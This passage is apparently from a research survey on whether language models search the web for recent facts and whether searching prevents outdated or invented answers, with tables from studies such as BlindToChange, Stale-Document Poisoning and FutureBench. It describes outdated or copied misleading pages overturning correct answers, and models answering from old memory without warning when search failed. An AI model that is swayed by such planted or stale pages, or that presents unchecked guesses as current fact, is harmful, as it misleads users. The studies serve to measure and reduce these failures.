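| Grok-4.3 | 3.81 / 3.30 | 4.13 / 3.57 | 4.24 / 4.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.29 / 3.41 | 3.47 / 3.30 | 3.72 / 3.85 |

Search raised factuality by 0.5 to 0.7 points for three of the models. For Claude, it slightly raised completeness and slightly lowered the other two scores. One explanation is that Claude searched for many prompts it could have answered well from memory, which reduced the average benefit. But Grok searched almost as often and still gained half a point in factuality, so frequent searching can't be the whole explanation. The two models also use different search engines and may use the results differently.

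The scores are too rough to support conclusions about small differences. Three people scored 30 of the responses, and the judge's factuality score was within one point of their median only 67% of the time. The three people agreed with each other on factuality barely more than they would have by chance. The judge may also have lacked a search tool. Amani and colleagues gave one to the model that checked individual claims in another part of the study, but they don't mention giving one to this judge. Without one, it could have marked down correct answers about recent events it had never learned about, which would understate the value of searching.

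Models received higher scores on prompts for which they chose not to search, from 3.85 to 4.42 for factuality. The researchers conclude that the models are quite good at judging when they don't need the web. That may be right, but those prompts may have been easier, and the judge was instructed to assess creative writing by its internal consistency. The researchers would have to make the models search on the same prompts to find out whether they had missed anything.

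### Written instructions about when to search

A developer can use the system prompt to tell a model when to search, but Anthropic leaves most of that decision to the model. According to its developer page *web search tool*, Claude decides when to use the tool once a developer adds it to a request.

Outsiders can't read all the instructions that apply in Anthropic's own apps. Anthropic publishes one version of the system prompt for each current model, and uses that version only in some chats with web search turned off. The versions for chats with search turned on remain private. Willison points out that the published prompts also leave out the tool descriptions, which may contain further rules.

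*Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), an Indonesian page where Anthropic publishes the prompt in English, states that Claude "neither confirms nor denies" claims about events after May 2026 that it can't verify without search. For current facts, such as who holds an office, Claude should give its latest information, warn that it may be out of date and direct the user to web search. These rules should reduce false denials, but they include no separate instruction for names the model doesn't recognise.

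Some rules don't depend on the model's confidence. If a user asks about an over-the-counter medicine for a child and search is available, Claude should look up the product's label. Without search, it must not give a dose from memory.

Anthropic also writes a few new facts into the prompt. One is that the company suspended access to Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. Both dates are after Claude Opus 5's cutoff, and the prompt includes an instruction not to deny that the suspension happened. This works for a few facts that many users will ask about, but nobody can list every new fact in advance.

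In the oldest prompt listed in *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), Anthropic instructs Claude to use a tool to find missing information before asking the user, and to search again if the first results are not relevant.

The evidence about chats with search turned on is less certain. An anonymous post, *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, compares what it presents as the full prompts of two Claude models. According to this text, Claude must search before answering any factual question about the present-day world, and its confidence "is not an excuse to skip search". Anthropic hasn't published this wording. If it is real, the rule would cover the confident but outdated answers that uncertainty-based triggers miss. The model would still have to recognise that a question concerns the present.

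### Exchanging the instructions between models

Amani and colleagues tested how much search instructions matter. They took the search rules for three OpenAI models from a public collection of leaked system prompts, so the wording is unofficial. They then put the rules into a common format and gave each model the rules written for the others.

The three sets of rules differ in emphasis:

- The rules for o4-mini require a search whenever a request needs information from after the cutoff, and tell the model to "err on the side of over-browsing".
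- The rules for GPT-4.1-mini call for a search "any time you would otherwise refuse to answer" because its knowledge might be out of date. This would turn abstentions like Mistral's into searches.
- The rules for GPT-5.3-chat are the most detailed. The researchers place one of them under the heading "Unfamiliar Term/Typo", but its text covers requests about named people, companies, products and places in general. Read literally, it would trigger a search for GPT-6 Astra whether or not the model recognised the name, and also for Shakespeare.

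The table shows for how many of the 1,000 prompts each model searched.

| Model | With GPT-5.3-chat's rules | With GPT-4.1-mini's rules | With o4-mini's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 145 | 169 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 407 | 417 | 440 |
| o4-mini | 478 | 640 | 634 |

Changing the rules altered the count by at most 162 prompts for any model, while changing the model under the same rules altered it by as many as 495. Even telling GPT-5.3-chat to err on the side of searching too much raised its count only from 140 to 169. A developer therefore can't assume that a new rule in the system prompt will fix missed searches, and a rule that works with one model may do little for another.

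The experiment counts searches over all prompts together, so it does not show whether the 29 extra searches by GPT-5.3-chat were for new facts it had been missing or for prompts it could already answer.

### What this evidence covers at the end of 2026

The products in the multiple-choice study use small or older models, and the newest model in the Max Planck-led study came out in May 2026. Neither study includes Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, and newer models like these could search much more reliably. In the donated conversations, models built for reasoning searched more often than others from the same company, and most leading models now reason before they answer. But GPT-5.3-chat, the newest of the three OpenAI models in the exchange of instructions, searched least, so a later release doesn't guarantee more searches.

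A developer can directly measure how reliably its current product searches for new facts, because the product's logs record each search. The test should use undated questions about new entities, familiar entities whose facts have changed, obscure old subjects and common knowledge, and it should require written answers rather than multiple choice.

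## Whether searching prevents invented answers

Searching doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Suppose a model's training data ends in August 2025, and in December 2026 it searches the web to find out which Claude model Anthropic advises developers to start with. It might search for "Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4", because those models appear in its training data, and get comparisons from 2025. A better query might still return nothing from Anthropic, or an old copy of its advice. The model may also give a name from its training data even after finding the current page, or answer without having found anything useful.

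### Queries built on outdated assumptions

In *BlindToChange*, Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) tested whether models check facts that a request depends on but doesn't mention. They collected 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office between February and June 2026, after the training cutoffs of all eight models tested. A language model wrote a direct question and an indirect request about each. For example, the computer scientist Tony Hoare died on 5 March 2026. The direct question was whether he is alive, and the indirect request was for veteran British computer scientists who could write a foreword for a new book. The researchers kept a request only if the tested model, with search turned off, recommended the person in all three attempts. If the model left Hoare out when it was able to search, it had probably discovered his death.

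The table shows accuracy on deaths for four of the models, using their developers' own search tools.

| Model | Direct question, low reasoning effort | Indirect request, low effort | Direct question, high effort | Indirect request, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% | 57.5% | 100% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.5% | 54.0% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.0% | 58.5% | 96.5% | 69.0% |
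| GLM-5.1 | 98.0% | 58.5% | 98.5% | 64.5% |

The models could find nearly every death when asked, but often didn't look. To see why, the researchers repeated the test with a shared search tool so they could read every query. The system prompt gave today's date, the model's cutoff and an instruction to search before answering anything time-sensitive. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and effort level, at least 75% of the failures on deaths still included no query that could have revealed the death. Some models hadn't searched at all, and others had searched only for other parts of the request. A model can therefore know today's date and its own cutoff and still not notice which of its assumptions might be out of date.

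*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found a related problem in longer searches by using a fixed collection of documents to trace where the key information in each query first appeared. For every model examined, more than half of the queries came from the model's own guesses rather than from retrieved information, and the share rose above 60% in later rounds.

Guessing an answer and then searching to confirm it can work for old facts, because the guess is often right. Without tools, six models answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly at least once in four attempts. When the researchers gave the models a search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer, the average fell to 6.2%. They conclude that the models mainly use search to confirm what they already suspect, and struggle when they can't find confirmation. The result doesn't fully establish this, since a cautious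 model that withheld an unconfirmed guess would also score lower.

A second test covered facts that no model could have learned in training. People wrote 335 questions, each depending on at least one obscure fact from the previous 90 days, such as a newly disclosed software flaw. Without tools, all the models scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2% and averaged 35.9%. The same models averaged 64.4% on BrowseComp, an older set of difficult browsing questions.

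Human searchers solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, so the new questions probably aren't harder to research. The drop ranged from 14 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 36 for Seed 2.0, so scores on old questions don't reliably predict how well a model finds new facts. The absolute scores are a poor guide to everyday use, because the questions are multi-step puzzles and the researchers discarded any that a person could solve within half an hour.

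### Results that miss the event

Models that search can also get simpler questions wrong. For *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote 320 questions in Chinese whose answers change daily, weekly or monthly. One is whether there are any performances tomorrow at the National Centre for the Performing Arts. For each question, a program fetches the correct answer from an official website during the test. Over six days in January 2026, the best of eight models, Doubao-Seed-1.8, answered 46.5% correctly, and GPT-5.2 answered 41.0%.

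The researchers analysed more than 7,000 failed attempts. In 20% of them, the model relied on snippets, the short extracts a search engine shows under each result, and never opened the official page. A snippet may leave out the answer or come from an earlier version of the page. In another 15%, the model opened the right page but read only part of it, often just the first few items of a list. In a further 10%, it relied on a poor source, such as a blog when a government site had the answer.

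Confusion about dates caused another 20%. One question asked which exhibitions were starting "this month" at the museum of the city where a certain institute had opened on 28 October 2025. A model correctly identified Shenzhen, but then used the date it had just retrieved instead of the current date, and looked for exhibitions starting in October 2025. The test took place in January 2026.

Instructions about the current time helped considerably. Qwen3-235B answered 16.0% of the questions correctly with the search program's original prompt. Accuracy rose to 24.6% when the prompt emphasised up-to-date information, and to 28.2% when it also required the model to establish the current time and convert phrases such as "yesterday" into dates. A warning not to confuse retrieved dates with today's date raised it to 30.6%. A separate test gives weaker evidence that such a warning helps. On questions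 like the one about Shenzhen, accuracy was 40.2% without the warning on 15 January and 40.4% with it on 20 January.

Commercial products may have improved in this respect. Among ChatGPT sessions that used search, the share with queries tied to the current year rose from 6% to 87% between January and May 2026, according to a measurement cited in *AX is the New AEO* (2026).

### Stale pages

A page can be genuine and relevant but out of date. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, each documented by official sources. They measured how often one outdated document made a model abandon a correct answer it had given without any documents.

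In one experiment, documents that conflicted with the models' prior knowledge overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's. The rates rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt told the model to follow the document in such conflicts. Even for GPT-5.5, a strong model, an outdated document overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers in a stress test.

The models in this experiment had already learned the new answer in training, so they had a reason to doubt the document. When a fact changes after the cutoff, an outdated page matches what the model learned. The old answer then appears to have two independent sources, and there is no conflict to signal that it may be wrong.

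### Memory against evidence

A model may not change its answer even when it has a current page, as EvoWiki showed for a small Llama model. Longer searches make this problem worse. In the *LiveBrowseComp* experiments, agents that retrieved a document supporting the right answer used it in their next three steps less than a third of the time.

Yet models can also be far too ready to believe what they read. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested this with 3,629 questions about news events, each paired with a passage that states the right answer, one that states a false answer, and one that doesn't contain the answer. This is compatible with models overlooking useful documents during a long search. The *FutureBench* passages that state an answer are short and direct, so they are hard to overlook. In a long search, a useful document may hold only one clue among many and compete with a theory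 that the model has already formed.

The questions include 1,827 about events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the cutoffs of the five models tested on them. The other 1,802 are about events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs of all six models. A date alone doesn't show what a model remembers, so Lai and Huang first asked each model its questions without a passage. They classed a question as known to that model if it answered correctly, and as unknown otherwise. The models correctly answered only 1.3% to 10.0% of the questions about the newer events.

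The table shows how often each model gave the false answer after reading the false passage. The baseline prompt warned that the passage might be wrong and told the model to give the answer it believed. The checking prompt told the model to check that the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, but to base its decision mainly on the passage.

| Model | Older events, baseline | Older events, checking prompt | Newer events, baseline | Newer events, checking prompt |
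|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.0% | 91.2% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 80.5% | 94.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 86.8% | 93.4% | 89.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 86.8% | 88.8% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 91.6% | 94.1% | 94.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | – | 71.6% | 60.9% |

With the baseline prompt, all five models tested on both sets accepted more false answers about newer events than about older ones. The older events are better evidence that memory explains the difference, because they include both questions whose answers the models knew and questions whose answers they didn't. GPT-5.1 accepted 33% of false answers when it knew the correct one and 76% when it didn't. o4-mini accepted 22% and 54%, respectively.

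Suppose 95% of retrieved passages are correct. A model with no memory of an event will be right most often if it accepts every passage, including the false ones. If it also has a memory that is right 95% of the time, and errors in the two sources are independent, each is about equally likely to be correct when they conflict, so the model has good reason to hesitate. A model with no memory never encounters this conflict, so asking it to compare the passage with its own knowledge does little to help it detect a false one.

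On older events, the checking prompt made all five models' answers worse, mainly because the models replaced right answers from memory. A different prompt warned that the passage might be deliberately misleading and told the model to trust its own knowledge first. This restored 546 of the 552 right answers that GPT-5.1 had lost under the checking prompt, and it barely affected accuracy when the passage was true.

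The prompts helped much less on newer events. Lai and Huang tried the warning prompt only with o4-mini, on 902 of the newer questions, and its acceptance of false answers fell from 82.3% to 75.2%. The checking prompt reduced acceptance for three models, but mostly by making them abstain, and they also abstained when the passages were true. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy with true passages fell from 71.6% to 56.0%.

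These are older models, and each saw only one passage, which Gemini 3 Flash had written to sound plausible and which named no source. A model can't be expected to tell from one such passage that a report about an unfamiliar event is false. With a real search tool, it could look for a second source.

### An answer when nothing was found

Search can also make a model less likely to abstain. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable ones included "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?", "How many eggs do tigers lay?" and "What is the capital of Georgia?", where Georgia could mean the country or the US state. The table shows the average results when the models searched a recent copy of Wikipedia.

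| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions, answered correctly | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Future events and unsolved problems, abstained | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| False premises, abstained | 69.6% | 60.7% |
| Missing context, abstained | 27.7% | 22.0% |

Xie and colleagues report that, with search, the overall abstention rate on unanswerable questions fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of the drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight models fell from 52.7% to 50.2%. The drop was more consistent with live web search, which lowered the rate by four to eight percentage points in all six models tested.

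One likely reason is that people write far more about what they know than about what nobody knows. The researchers classified the retrieved documents by whether they seemed to support an answer or indicated that there was none. When every document seemed to support an answer, the models abstained 16% to 20% of the time, depending on the model. When every document indicated that there was no answer, they abstained 89% to 99% of the time. Only 13% to 22% of the retrieved documents indicated that there was no answer.

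Search is still worthwhile for most purposes. If a right answer and a correct abstention count equally, the average gain on answerable questions outweighs the loss on unanswerable ones as long as at least about a third of the questions have answers. The loss matters most for questions about invented entities or events that haven't happened yet, which searching can't answer.

A search can also fail because the answer exists but isn't in the collection. To test this, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, removed the relevant Wikipedia articles for 557 questions. An ordinary search tool still returns its five closest matches, so a failed search looks much like a successful one. The researchers compared this tool with one that reported finding no reliable results, and with the ordinary tool plus a system prompt telling the model to answer "unknown" if it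 lacked supporting evidence. The table shows how often each model abstained, averaged over two question collections.

| Model | Ordinary tool | Tool that reports a miss | Ordinary tool with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 19% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 100% | 42% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 21% |

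The two newest Claude models answered from memory even when the tool reported a miss, and they were right on 39% of the questions. That strategy is defensible for old trivia but would be a bad one for post-cutoff questions, where the model remembers either nothing or an outdated answer, though these models might abstain more often when they recall nothing. *AlphaEval* (2026) found that when search tools failed to find current information for reports on recent AI developments, models used old training data without warning that it might be out of date.

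### What a system needs after the trigger

A system should check dates before it relies on a page, but putting dates beside a document isn't enough. Ahmed and colleagues took 50 cases in which advice had been reversed and showed models the same document with two different current dates, one before the reversal and one after. The change of date had little effect on the answers. When the prompt gave the date the advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in at least 47. Web pages rarely state when their advice expires, so a system usually has to look for a newer page that replaces the old one. Ranking newer documents higher reduced the harm from outdated ones by 4.6 to 10.0 points, but only when the dates were accurate.

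Publication dates are often misleading. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes that a page can keep its original date after its owner has added newer material. The paper's forecasting system therefore uses a second model to check the text of each search result for signs of later events.

Checking sources means opening the page closest to the event, such as a developer's own specifications, and looking for independent confirmation. Counting the pages that agree is a poor substitute, because many may copy one another. In *EchoSpec* (2026), increasing the number of copies of a misleading claim from one to eight cut the share of searches that reached the primary evidence from 53–72% to 20–31%. The copies filled the top results, and the agents stopped looking. Agents that did reach the primary evidence generally weighed it well.

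Finally, the system needs a second chance to abstain, after the search. A tool that reports a miss would help some models, but the tool must first detect the miss. In Chandradevan and colleagues' two collections, a simple detector that used only the search engine's relevance scores caught 16% and 37% of the misses. Prompts can also help. When Xie and colleagues reminded six models that abstaining was a valid response, abstention on unanswerable questions rose from 50.2% to 60.2%, and correct answers to answerable ones fell by only 1.5 points.

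Training can either remove this second chance or strengthen it. In *EchoSpec*, 100 steps of training that rewarded only correct answers reduced a search agent's abstentions from 47% to between 3% and 14% on questions whose evidence was missing. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, instead gave some reward for abstaining. A fixed reward was hard to set. For a model without prior training in search, even 0.05 points, compared with 1 for a right answer, led it to abstain on 99.9% of questions. Their solution makes the reward depend on the question:

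basic reward for abstaining = 1 − p^γ

The reward for abstaining depends on *p*, which is how often an earlier version of the model answered the question correctly with search, and γ, which controls how strongly training favours attempting an answer. With γ at 0.2, abstaining earns 0.13 points on a question the earlier version got right half the time, and 0.45 on one it got right one time in 20. The method also adjusts the reward during training if the model abstains more or less often than expected. Compared with training that gave no reward for abstaining, the method reduced wrong answers from 43.6% to 27.9% of all questions, while right answers fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%.

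The questions came from older Wikipedia-based collections, so the method still needs to be tested on recent events. A developer could collect questions about last month's news and, for half of them, hide the relevant pages from the search tool. The developer could then use the same questions to calibrate a confidence threshold for answers given after a search.
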